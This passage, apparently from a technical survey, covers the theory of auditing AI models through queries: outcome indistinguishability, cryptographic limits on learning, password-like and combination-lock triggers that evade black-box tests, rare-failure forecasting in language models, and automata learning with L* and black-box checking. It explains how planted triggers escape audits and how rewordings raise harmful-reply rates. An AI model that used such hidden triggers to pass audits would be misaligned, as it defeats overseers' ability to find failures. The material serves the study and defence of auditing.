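Query access can still matter when the auditor wants to know whether a tool's predictions are good. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving five years. Each patient lives those five years only once, so the board can't check an individual probability directly. Instead, it receives patient files with outcomes that are either real or simulated. Each simulated outcome is drawn at random using the program's prediction, so a patient with a predicted 70% chance of surviving is marked as a survivor with probability 0.7.

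The program passes if the board can't tell real files from simulated ones. More exactly, a test is a procedure that takes a file and outputs 1 or 0. For every test in some family, the probability of a 1 must differ by at most ε between real and simulated files. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access. In the table, s is the size of a test in logic gates, q is the number of queries a test may make, and d is the number of bits describing a patient.

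| Level | What the board gets besides files and outcomes | Size of program that is enough to pass |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | order of s/ε² |
| Sample access | The prediction for each patient in the files | order of s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Predictions for any patients it asks about | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The program's full code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)), for tests of size polynomial in d and the code's length |

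To pass an audit with no access, the program need only be right on average within each of many groups of patients. With sample access, it must also be calibrated within each group, so that among members given a 70% chance of survival, about 70% survive.

The sizes in the table don't depend on how complicated the real causes of survival are. Dwork and colleagues construct the programs by repeated auditing. Whenever a test distinguishes real files from simulated ones, they use that test to correct the program, and they show that the number of corrections is at most on the order of 1/ε². At the oracle level, a test may query the program up to q times, so each corrected version may have to contain q copies of the previous one, which is why q appears with such a large exponent.

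They then show that this growth is to some extent unavoidable. The proof is based on counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Counting cliques of size k seems to take time that grows like a power of the network's size, with an exponent proportional to k. But the count is easy to check with help from someone who can count slightly smaller cliques. To count triangles, for example, one can ask how many connections there are among each point's neighbours, add up the answers and divide by three.

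In the proof, the "patients" fall into blocks, and the outcomes in each block come from a harder calculation than those in the block before. To test one block, the board queries the program for predictions about the previous block and uses them to check the outcomes in the current one. This lets the board check a calculation that it could not carry out itself. The tests take about d³ time and make about d queries, where each patient's description has d² bits. If clique counting is as hard as it seems, then for ε = 1/(100k), no program that runs in much less than d^(αk) time can pass all the tests, where α is a fixed positive constant. Since k can be any whole number, the exponent αk has no upper limit, while the tests still take only about d³ time.

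The result shows that a fairly small program can always satisfy a board that has only sample access, whatever the truth about the patients. In the constructed case, a board with the same computing power that can also query will catch every small program, including the one that satisfied the first board. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction tools, such as those used by courts, should have at least query access.

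This is a good argument against relying on records alone, but it rests on a specially constructed case, and nobody has shown that the typical risk score used in a court is of this kind. The theorem also doesn't show that code access is more useful than query access. Code is at least as useful as queries, but the enormous size in the last row is only an upper bound.

A program can also pass with predictions that aren't true. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell which are which. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival would then pass every feasible test, even if the board had its code.

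### When queries do not help

Conjunctions and small trees are simple enough for queries to reveal their structure. Angluin and Kharitonov (1991) show in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that an auditor cannot learn some richer classes with any feasible number of queries. Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Some of these systems remain secure even if an attacker can first have as many other messages decrypted as they like.

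Suppose the audited model is a decryption function, which takes an encrypted bit as input and outputs the bit. An attacker has the same access as an auditor, because the attacker can make random examples by encrypting random bits, and each request for a decryption is a membership query. If the auditor could learn to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, the attacker could break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure against this attacker, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in a class that contains these decryption functions, even with queries.

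Angluin and Kharitonov show that no efficient query method can learn all Boolean formulas, assuming that inverting RSA encryption or one of two other standard cryptographic problems is hard. Under the same assumption, the result also holds for threshold circuits of constant depth, which are in effect neural networks with a few layers of linear classifiers. The networks that are hard to learn have a cryptographic key built into them, and a network trained on ordinary data may well be easier.

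Angluin and Kharitonov use digital signatures in a separate argument about DNF formulas. Suppose a lending tool accepts only files with a valid signature from a credit bureau. The auditor can't forge the signature, so the tool rejects every file they invent, and the only useful queries concern files they already had. Angluin and Kharitonov use this idea to show that if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, DNF formulas are either learnable without queries (when neither the formula nor the distribution is too complex) or not learnable even with them. This auditor would gain more from being able to issue valid test files than from being allowed more queries.

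The argument allows distributions from which the auditor can't generate examples, such as the bureau's signed files. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help with DNF formulas when the auditor can generate examples. Queries are enough for at least one such distribution, the uniform one, for which Trevisan and Etesami mention a polynomial-time algorithm by Jeffrey Jackson. For arbitrary distributions, Servedio's 2025 survey still lists no polynomial-time algorithm for DNF formulas of polynomial size, with or without queries.

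In agnostic learning, the audited model need not belong to the hypothesis class, and the goal is a description about as accurate as the best one in the class. Feldman proves that membership queries do not help a learner that must work for every distribution, in the sense that if an efficient algorithm with queries exists, an efficient algorithm without them also exists.

The proof runs an algorithm that uses queries on a large random sample of the model's decisions, without querying the model itself. The algorithm receives the recorded decision if it queries an input in the sample, and 1 for any other input, regardless of what the real model would have decided. These answers describe a possible model, and the algorithm has to work for every model and every distribution, including the one that draws inputs only from the sample. It must therefore find a description that fits the sample nearly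 as well as the best in the class. By uniform convergence, that description is also nearly the best in the class for the whole population. The algorithm succeeds even though most of the answers it receives may be invented, so it doesn't need the real model's answers to its queries.

The same reasoning applies to finding the group that a tool treats worst. If a method with queries could find this group efficiently for every population, an auditor could also find it efficiently from records alone. Queries therefore don't remove the computational hardness that Kearns and colleagues found.

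Most auditors, however, care about one particular population, and Feldman's negative result doesn't cover methods designed for a single known distribution. For the uniform distribution, Feldman proves that if one-way functions exist, there is a class that an auditor can learn agnostically with queries but not from random examples. The construction again hides secret keys in the function's outputs, but it spreads them over nearly all the inputs, because a model that only roughly fits the class could have garbled outputs on any small block of inputs.

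## Rare failures that queries can miss

The encryption examples show that some models are too hard to describe in full if certain cryptographic problems are hard. A proof of only a few lines shows, without any such assumption, that finding a single rare failure can also be infeasible.

### The password argument

Suppose an auditor knows that a model fails on at most one of N possible inputs, and wants to certify that it fails on none. As with the filter, there are N + 1 candidates, one of them flawless. If the auditor queries an input x and the model behaves safely, this rules out only the candidate that fails on x, because all the others behave safely on x too. After q different queries with safe answers, N − q flawed candidates remain, along with the flawless one. As long as q is less than N, the auditor could be wrong whether they certify the model or refuse to, so certainty takes N queries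 in the worst case.

Basing each query on the earlier answers doesn't help. Until the auditor queries the failing input, every answer is "safe", so an adaptive strategy is equivalent to a list of inputs fixed in advance. Randomizing the queries doesn't help much either. If the failing input is equally likely to be anywhere, an auditor making q queries finds it with probability at most q/N, so a 95% chance of finding it takes at least 0.95N queries.

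For the filter with 40 features, N is 2⁴⁰, and trying every combination at 1,000 queries a second would take about 35 years. At a million queries a second it would take 13 days, but ten more features would raise that to 36 years. For a 95% chance of finding the failure, an auditor who chooses the inputs needs about a third as many queries as the 3.3 trillion random draws, and only because the auditor never tries the same input twice.

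### Combination locks

A trigger can also be a sequence, such as a particular series of messages to a chatbot. The standard model for this is a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of n states and may move to another state each time it receives one of d possible inputs. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* describes an automaton that works like a combination lock. Its states form a row, and in each state before the last, one input moves the machine a step forward and any other input sends it back to the start. Every state except the last produces the same output.

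To reach that state, the auditor has to send the right n − 1 inputs in order, and there are d^(n−1) possible sequences. That is a million sequences with seven states and ten possible inputs, and 2⁴⁰ with 41 states and two possible inputs, which is as many as the filter has inputs. Each extra state multiplies the number of sequences by d but makes the machine's description only slightly longer. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, notes that because of passwords like these, no polynomial-time method can identify every automaton from membership queries alone, even if the auditor knows a limit on the number of states.

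Such a limit makes a finite set of tests enough in principle. The mathematician Edward Moore showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine without one. If an auditor sends a machine 1,000 inputs, a larger machine could behave the same way for 1,000 steps while counting them, and then do something different at step 1,001. The experiment would give the same results for both.

A language model with fixed weights and a maximum conversation length has a limited number of states, but the limit is far too large to help an auditor. An agent that saves notes to files may have no limit, since its files can keep growing.

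### Estimating the risk in deployment

An auditor who can't rule out a failure may still want to estimate how much harm a model will do on average. Srivastava's bound for the driver in the snow applied to an auditor who only sees random test inputs. Srivastava also proves a bound for an auditor who can choose any input and adapt to the answers. In the proof, each input is a trigger with probability ε, and the triggers are so scattered that earlier answers give no clue to where the next one is. Every query then hits a trigger with probability ε, however the auditor chooses it, and m queries hit one with probability at most mε. If they all miss, the auditor can't tell the model from a safe one. Let L be the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. For at least one model, the auditor's expected error is then at least

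(εL/4) · (1 − mε).

This is a much weaker result than the one about snow. Because the triggers are scattered evenly, they also make up only about ε of the inputs in deployment, so the model's average loss is only about εL higher than a safe model's. With ε = 1 in 100,000, L = 1 and 10,000 queries, the adaptive bound guarantees an error of about 2 in a million, whereas the bound for snow, with the same ε and the same number of drives, was 11 percentage points. An auditor who made no queries and assumed the model was safe would be off by only about 1 in 100,000. Even that error may be unacceptable if a single failure would be a catastrophe, but then the auditor needs to know whether any failure exists, which the password argument already covers.

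A large error requires triggers that are rare among the inputs an auditor could try but common in deployment. Srivastava gets this from a cryptographic assumption, under which someone in deployment holds a secret for producing triggers that no auditor could feasibly find. But ordinary secrecy can be enough. If someone who knows the filter's combination sends it nothing else, the filter fails on every input it receives, and the password argument still applies to the auditor. Both cases require somebody to know the trigger and use it, unlike the case of snow, which isn't a secret.

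Srivastava contrasts these limits with a positive result for auditors who have the weights. The auditor uses a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internals and guesses whether an input is a trigger. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe flags, α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the average loss in deployment to within t with 95% confidence, the theorem requires

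18 · ln(240) / (γ²t²)

inputs from deployment, and as many again from the test distribution. This number doesn't depend on how rare the triggers are in testing, which makes access to the weights look very powerful.

However, this auditor also has a sample of deployment inputs, which the black-box auditors did not have. Without the weights, the auditor could still run the model on each input in the sample and average the losses. For t = 0.02, Hoeffding's formula requires about 4,600 inputs. The probe theorem requires about 247,000 of each kind even if the probe is perfect, and 385,000 if the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs.

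Srivastava's estimate also contains an error, because it adjusts the measured losses for the probe's mistakes without accounting for how many inputs the probe flags. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, a fifth of deployment inputs are triggers, and the model always fails on triggers and never on anything else. The true average loss is 0.20, but the formula gives 0.11, however much data the auditor collects. Weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by their sizes fixes this, but then the probe cancels out of the formula and leaves the plain average of the losses. Access to the model's weights might still help an auditor who has no deployment inputs or can't judge the outputs, but this theorem doesn't prove that.

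### Failures that give warning

An obvious objection is that real failures don't work like passwords. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have password-like failures.

Real failures often cover many inputs. If the filter fails whenever ten particular features have particular values, it fails on 2³⁰ inputs, or one in 1,024. About 3,070 random queries then have a 95% chance of finding a failure. Real failures may also give partial signals. Suppose the filter's output showed how many of the 40 features matched the secret combination. The auditor could then find the whole combination in 41 queries by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the number went up.

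Language models often give signals of this kind, because a prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of requests produced at least one harmful reply.

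### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that testing has not yet produced. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to the score −ln(−ln p). They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it.

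Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.06%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1.1%. The scores are −2.0 and −1.5, so a prompt that is ten times rarer scores 0.5 higher. Extending the line to prompts 100 times rarer than one in 1,000 gives a score of −0.5, so one prompt in 100,000 should have at least a 19% chance of producing the behaviour. An auditor could forecast this from 1,000 prompts, even if none of them had produced a harmful reply.

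Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

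In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed sentence, which the researchers calculated from the model's word probabilities. An auditor with only black-box access would have to estimate p by sampling many replies. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by 17 percentage points on average, and three-quarters of the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%.

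*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind these forecasts. The highest scores must stay on a straight line beyond the test data, and the test prompts must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in deployment. A model that fails when given a password can violate both assumptions. If it has no chance of failing on any other prompt, tests without the password provide no line to extend.

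The assumptions can also fail when the model has no password. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. They also point out that if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method based on common prompts can work.

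Their solution is to fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error, using a training signal that discourages the model from becoming riskier. This reduced the squared error on new inputs by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps, and by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a word secret. An outside auditor can't do this without the developer's help, and the forecast then applies to the retrained model rather than the original.

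### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but for one of the rewordings it was 19%. Testing a single wording therefore tells an auditor little about the request, although an auditor who tries many wordings has a good chance of finding one that draws a harmful reply.

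To measure such small probabilities, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely it is under the original model. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would with plain sampling. The method requires access to the weights, and it works well only if the altered model produces the same kinds of harmful reply as the original.

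They also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both groups, which makes the test prompts more representative than an auditor could usually expect.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model and use its internal representations to find the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in a failure. They then devote more of the sampling budget to those replies. This depends on the internal representations showing signs of the failure before it happens.

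An auditor without access to the internals can do something similar with prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply. They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest replies. They then slightly alter those prompts to get 900 more whose replies are at least as long as the shortest of the 100, and repeat the process. Each round moves to replies that are about ten times rarer.

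For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first replies had at least 878 tokens (word pieces). The next two cut-offs were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the replies in the final round reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply that long is therefore about 0.1³ × 0.335, or 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply on average. The advantage grows for rarer behaviours, since each further factor of ten takes only 900 more queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that an auditor who sees no failures with plain sampling can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, and it argues for other methods, including ones that use a model's activations. Eshra and colleagues, however, compared their estimates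 with plain sampling in only four cases, and they make no claims about accuracy for much rarer behaviours.

The probabilities also refer to an artificial set of prompts. Eshra and colleagues generate these prompts by using a small language model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts, and using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour happens in real use.

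The method also needs a graded measure of severity, and it requires that prompts similar to a bad one be more likely than average to be bad. Reply length meets both conditions well enough. With the 40-feature filter, the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly all return "safe", and the auditor would have no reason to keep any 100 of them over the rest.

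## Checking a complete description: equivalence queries

An auditor could find the filter's secret combination with a single question if someone were able to answer it. The auditor proposes the description "safe on all 1.1 trillion inputs" and asks whether it is correct. The answer is either "yes", which certifies the filter, or "no" with an input on which the description is wrong, which can only be the secret combination.

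This question is called an equivalence query, and the input given with a "no" is called a counterexample. Whoever answers may choose any counterexample, however unhelpful, so a learning method has to work with any of them.

### Questions about whole sets

Angluin's 1988 paper also defined several related questions about sets. Suppose the unknown set is all the requests a chatbot grants, and P is a set of requests the auditor describes.

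| Query | What the auditor asks | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Does the chatbot grant exactly the requests in P? | A request on which P and the chatbot differ |
| Superset | Does P contain every request the chatbot grants? | A request outside P that the chatbot grants |
| Subset | Does the chatbot grant every request in P? | A request in P that the chatbot refuses |
| Disjointness | Does the chatbot refuse every request in P? | A request in P that the chatbot grants |

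If P is the company's policy, the superset query tests safety by checking whether everything the model permits lies inside P. The subset query checks whether the model permits everything in P, which detects a chatbot that refuses things it should allow. The names are easy to mix up because they describe P, the auditor's set, and not the model's set.

A superset query requires the auditor to write down only the policy, while an equivalence query requires a full description of the model. Even so, it is hard to write a policy so precise that every possible request is clearly inside or outside it. A "yes" to the superset query certifies that no failing input exists. Angluin gives an example in which a superset query reveals far more than other types of query. The unknown set contains a single string of n bits, and every set the auditor proposes must also contain a single string. Finding the string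 can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries with membership, equivalence, subset and disjointness queries combined, but the counterexample to one superset query is the string itself.

### Learning an automaton with L*

Equivalence queries are most useful when combined with membership queries. In 1987 Angluin published an algorithm called L* that uses both to learn any finite automaton.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a forbidden request but complies when a user makes it twice in a row. The auditor labels each message r if it is the forbidden request and o if it is anything else. With these labels, the chatbot is an automaton with three states, though the auditor doesn't know that yet.

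The auditor keeps a table with a row for each conversation tried so far. The table starts with three rows: the empty conversation, r, and o. None of them ends in a harmful reply, so nothing distinguishes them, and the first hypothesis has a single state, in which the chatbot always refuses. The auditor submits this hypothesis as an equivalence query. The answer is "no", with the counterexample rr.

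The auditor now adds rows for r and rr, and for each of these followed by one more message. The empty conversation and r still look alike, since neither ends in a harmful reply. But one more r produces a refusal after the empty conversation and a harmful reply after r, so the two can't have left the chatbot in the same state. Van Heerdt, Kappé and colleagues (2020), in *A Categorical Framework for Learning Generalised Tree Automata*, call such a table inconsistent. The repair is a new column that records what happens after one more r:

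| Conversation | Harmful reply now? | Harmful reply after one more r? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no |
| r | no | yes |
| rr | yes | yes |
| o | no | no |
| ro | no | no |
| rrr | yes | yes |
| rro | no | no |

Conversations with the same entries count as the same state, so the new hypothesis has three states. The table also shows how each message moves the chatbot between states. For example, ro has the same entries as the empty conversation, so after a single r, any other message returns the chatbot to its starting state. This hypothesis is correct, so the second equivalence query returns "yes". The auditor has used answers about eleven conversations and can now predict the chatbot's behaviour in conversations of any length.

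If a conversation one message longer than a known state has entries that match none of the states, the table is not closed, and the auditor adds that conversation as a new state.

L* needs few equivalence queries because every counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, and the hypothesis can never have more states than the automaton. Two conversations that lead to the same state always have the same entries, so the table never counts them as different states. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, from the University of Oxford, derive a bound for a version of the algorithm. For an automaton with m states and d possible inputs, it takes at most m equivalence queries and about

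m²(1 + d) + m·log₂(ℓ)

membership queries, where ℓ is the length of the longest counterexample. For the combination lock with 41 states and two inputs, and counterexamples of 40 inputs, that comes to about 5,300 membership queries. With membership queries alone, the auditor might have to try 2⁴⁰ sequences. The equivalence queries do the hard part, since any counterexample to "the output never changes" must contain the combination.

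### Why neither kind of query is enough alone

A learner that uses both kinds of query together can therefore learn finite automata in polynomial time. Combination locks show that membership queries alone are not enough for this. Angluin proved in 1990 that equivalence queries alone are not enough either, without relying on any unproven assumption about complexity.

Suppose the auditor may only propose descriptions of the form "the filter fails on exactly this input". An unhelpful teacher (the usual name for whoever answers) can reply each time that the filter is safe on that input. Each reply rules out only one candidate, so the auditor may need 2⁴⁰ − 1 attempts. The description "always safe" works much better because, on each input, it agrees with nearly all the candidates, so any counterexample to it rules out nearly all of them.

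An auditor who could always propose the majority verdict of the remaining candidates would eliminate at least half of them with every counterexample. For the 3⁴⁰ conjunctions on 40 features, that would take at most 63 equivalence queries. But Angluin's proof constructs families of small automata whose majority verdict no small automaton can express. For any automaton of moderate size that the auditor proposes, there is an input on which almost every candidate disagrees with it. The teacher returns that input as the counterexample, which eliminates only the few candidates that agree with the proposed automaton on it.

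An auditor with unlimited time could propose every automaton in turn, but covering all automata with n states takes more than 2ⁿ steps (Stephan, *Advanced Automata Theory 11 Regular Languages and Learning Theory*).

### Who could answer an equivalence query?

In an audit, it is unclear who would be the teacher. The company is the obvious candidate because it has the weights, but to say "yes" honestly, it would have to compare the auditor's description with the model on every possible input, which can be infeasible even with the weights. The company also benefits from a "yes". The auditor can check a "no" by running the counterexample on the model, but has no such check for a "yes".

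Users of a deployed system, or hackers rewarded for each flaw they report, can fill part of the teacher's role. They supply counterexamples to the claim that the system follows its policy, but a lack of reports does not confirm that claim. Researchers have also tried to answer equivalence queries using a network's internal states, which requires access to the weights.

People who learn models of ordinary software have the same problem. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) notes that a perfect teacher often doesn't exist when the system is a black box. The usual substitute is to run many tests and answer "yes" if none of them shows a disagreement. The learned model is then guaranteed to match the system only on the sequences somebody has tried.

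### Random tests instead of a teacher

Angluin proposed the simplest version of this substitute, which is to test each hypothesis on random inputs. If the system and the hypothesis disagree on one of them, that input is the counterexample. If they agree on all of them, the auditor stops and accepts the hypothesis. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the auditor needs

qᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

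random tests, rounded up. This is the formula for seeing a rare failure, with an allowed risk of δ/2ⁱ at the i-th check. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes that check with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these risks add up to at most δ however many checks there are. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first check takes 369 tests, the second 439 and the tenth 993.

(The same formula in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015), which applies the method to computer programs, has 1/(1 − δ) in place of 1/δ, because δ there stands for the confidence and not the risk.)

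With this change, the auditor gets a PAC guarantee instead of an exact description. With 95% confidence, the final hypothesis is wrong on at most 1% of inputs from the distribution that supplied the tests. Suppose one real conversation in 100,000 ends with the forbidden request made twice in a row. There is a 99.6% chance that none of the 369 random conversations in the first check does, in which case the auditor would accept the first hypothesis, that the chatbot always refuses. The guarantee would still hold, because this hypothesis is wrong on far fewer than 1% of conversations, but the audit would have missed the one important exception. Setting ε to 1 in 100,000 raises the first check to about 369,000 tests. Even then, the guarantee would not cover conversations with a user who has learned that asking twice works.

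An advantage of the random version is that it doesn't require the system to be a finite automaton. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) points out that it can run on any language for which membership queries can be answered. If no automaton matches the system exactly, the process might never end, so the paper sets a maximum number of rounds. A hypothesis that passes the random check before that limit still has the PAC guarantee.

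### Black-box checking

Random tests do not use what the auditor already knows about the system or what the policy forbids. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) uses both by combining L* with two techniques from software engineering. Model checking searches all the states of a known automaton for a way to violate a stated property. Conformance testing looks for a sequence of inputs on which a known automaton and a black box differ.

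The auditor runs L* until it produces a hypothesis, then applies a model checker to that hypothesis. If the model checker finds a violation, the auditor tries the same inputs on the real system. If the system misbehaves too, the audit has found a real failure; otherwise, the auditor has a counterexample to improve the hypothesis. If the model checker finds no violation, the auditor uses conformance testing to look for a counterexample. The process ends when the hypothesis passes both checks.

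The method assumes that the system is deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same result, and that the auditor can always reset it to its starting state. The auditor must also know all the possible inputs and an upper limit n on the number of states. If the hypothesis has k states, up to n − k may still be undiscovered. The standard conformance test, due to Vasilevskii and Chow, takes the system to each known state in turn, tries every sequence of up to n − k inputs from there, and then sends a few more inputs to check which state the system has reached.

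For the chatbot that gives in to a repeated request, the first hypothesis has one state. If the auditor knows that the chatbot has at most three states, it is enough to try all six conversations of one or two messages. One of these is rr, so the auditor is certain to find the failure, however rarely real users ask twice.

However, the number of queries grows quickly with the limit n. With k states found and d possible inputs, the test takes on the order of k²·dⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ queries. Suppose the auditor has found 20 states and there are 10 possible inputs. If the limit is also 20, the test takes about 4,000 queries. With a limit of 25 it takes 400 million, and with a limit of 30 it takes 40 trillion. Raising the limit by one state multiplies the number of queries by 10 because the undiscovered states could form a combination lock attached to any of the known ones. Peled and colleagues use such locks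 to prove that every black-box method needs exponentially many queries in n in the worst case.

Checking the property is hard only because the auditor lacks the system's complete state diagram. With the diagram, model checking would take time roughly proportional to the product of the number of states in the system, the number of states in the automaton that expresses the property, and the number of inputs. For a system with 30 states and 10 inputs, and a property automaton with two states, that is about 600 steps.

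If the system does contain a violation, the exponential part of the work depends on the system's actual number of states, not on the limit. Setting the limit much too high therefore adds work mainly when the system has no violation. Without any limit, the auditor can run the method for as long as time allows, and any violation of a safety rule it finds is still real. Peled and colleagues show that if it finds none, either the system is correct, or both the system and its shortest violation are larger than some size that depends on the time spent. This conclusion is weaker than a certificate, but unlike a PAC guarantee, it doesn't depend on any distribution of inputs.

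Peled and colleagues call combination locks "rather pathological" and show that, for almost all randomly generated automata, a test of polynomial length finds a violation if there is one. Certifying that there is no violation still takes exponentially long. The result also gives little assurance to an auditor who suspects a planted trigger, because whoever planted it could have built a combination lock.

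### Results on real software

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested the method on 77 models of Bluetooth devices, secure network connections and industrial controllers. Most earlier projects had learned as complete a model as they could and applied the model checker only at the end. Pellen and colleagues checked every intermediate hypothesis, as the 1999 paper had proposed. Where the full model was learnable, they found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only at the end.

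They also used 30 systems from the industrial part of RERS 2019, a verification competition. These systems were based on controller software from the chip-equipment maker ASML. They limited each conformance test to a million queries, so they could not always learn the full model, but they still found 94% of the violations of safety properties. One system had 3,966 states, but hypotheses with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it violated 5 of its 17 properties. An auditor can therefore find real failures with a description that is wrong about most of the system, by testing each suspected violation on the system itself.

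On a subset of the benchmarks, they also compared black-box checking with testing that works directly from the specification and doesn't learn a model. They allowed this testing ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. It found violations of about 70% of the properties that black-box checking had shown to be violated, and only about a quarter of those were found in every one of the 50 repetitions. Black-box checking found violations of all these properties in every repetition.

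These are good results for finding failures, but they are not evidence that the method can certify a system. Pellen and colleagues simulated the systems from existing models, so they knew the complete automaton behind every benchmark and could calculate that they had found 94% of the violations. For most benchmarks, they also skipped the final conformance test once the hypothesis was correct. An auditor wouldn't know that it was correct and would have to keep testing. The simulated systems were also deterministic and had at most about 200 possible inputs.

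A language model has far more possible inputs, so an auditor would have to group them, as in the example with r and o. Pellen and colleagues do something similar with an adapter, a program that translates a small set of abstract inputs into the real messages a system accepts. The auditor then assumes that the inputs in each group are interchangeable. If the chatbot gives in only to a politely worded repetition, an auditor who treats all repetitions alike will get contradictory answers, or will miss the failure if every repetition they try is rude. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) applies automata learning to the strategies of AI agents and uses a language model to guide the grouping.

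### When part of the system is known

A company might give an auditor the code that surrounds a model but not the model itself. Elkind, Genest and colleagues (2006), in *Grey-Box Checking*, study systems of this kind, in which some components are fully known and others are black boxes. (This differs from the usual meaning of "grey-box" in AI audits.)

If the auditor can test the unknown component separately, the number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the known part. If the auditor can only test the whole system, checking it takes more tests than checking the unknown component alone, but fewer than treating everything as one black box. Suppose the known part has 20 states, the unknown part has at most 3, and there are 4 possible inputs. Leaving out constant factors, the standard method could need about 5 × 10³⁹ tests if the auditor ignored the known part, while an algorithm from Elkind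 and colleagues needs about half a million.

It works by listing every automaton that the unknown part could be. The auditor combines each candidate with the known part, calculates an input sequence on which this combination and the current hypothesis differ, and tries that sequence on the real system. Each test eliminates either the candidate or the hypothesis. The number of candidates grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of unknown states, and Elkind and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable when the auditor can't separate the components.

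In practice, this takes fewer queries but more computing time. On a model of a computer memory system with 48 states, the standard conformance test took 46 million tests and 190 minutes. The algorithm that lists candidates took only 1,731 tests but still needed 170 minutes, most of which must have been spent working out what to test. A combination worked best. It mainly uses a conformance test that skips sequences differing only in the order of unrelated inputs, and turns to the list of candidates when short sequences reveal nothing. This took about 400,000 tests and two minutes. On another system with 73 states, knowing one component made almost no difference, because short tests were already enough to tell the states apart.

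A system's error messages can also reveal part of its structure. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, consider programs that reject an invalid input and also show whether it could have been the beginning of a valid one. They adapt L* to use this information and prove that doing so always reduces the number of queries, as long as some inputs cannot be extended into valid ones. For example, if a system accepts only one sequence of 40 yes/no answers and reports the first mistake, an auditor can find the sequence one answer at a time in 40 queries. This information does not help with a combination lock that returns to the start after a mistake, because every wrong sequence could still be the beginning of one that opens it.

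## Between outputs and weights: scores, gradients and explanations

An error message that marks the first mistake gives an auditor more information than a bare "rejected". Many systems could return even more, such as a score, the probability of every possible next word, or an explanation of the decision. The number of queries this extra information saves depends on the model, and for linear models it saves nearly all of them.

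### One lending tool, several kinds of answer

Suppose a lending tool takes in d = 20 numerical features of each applicant and computes the score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b.

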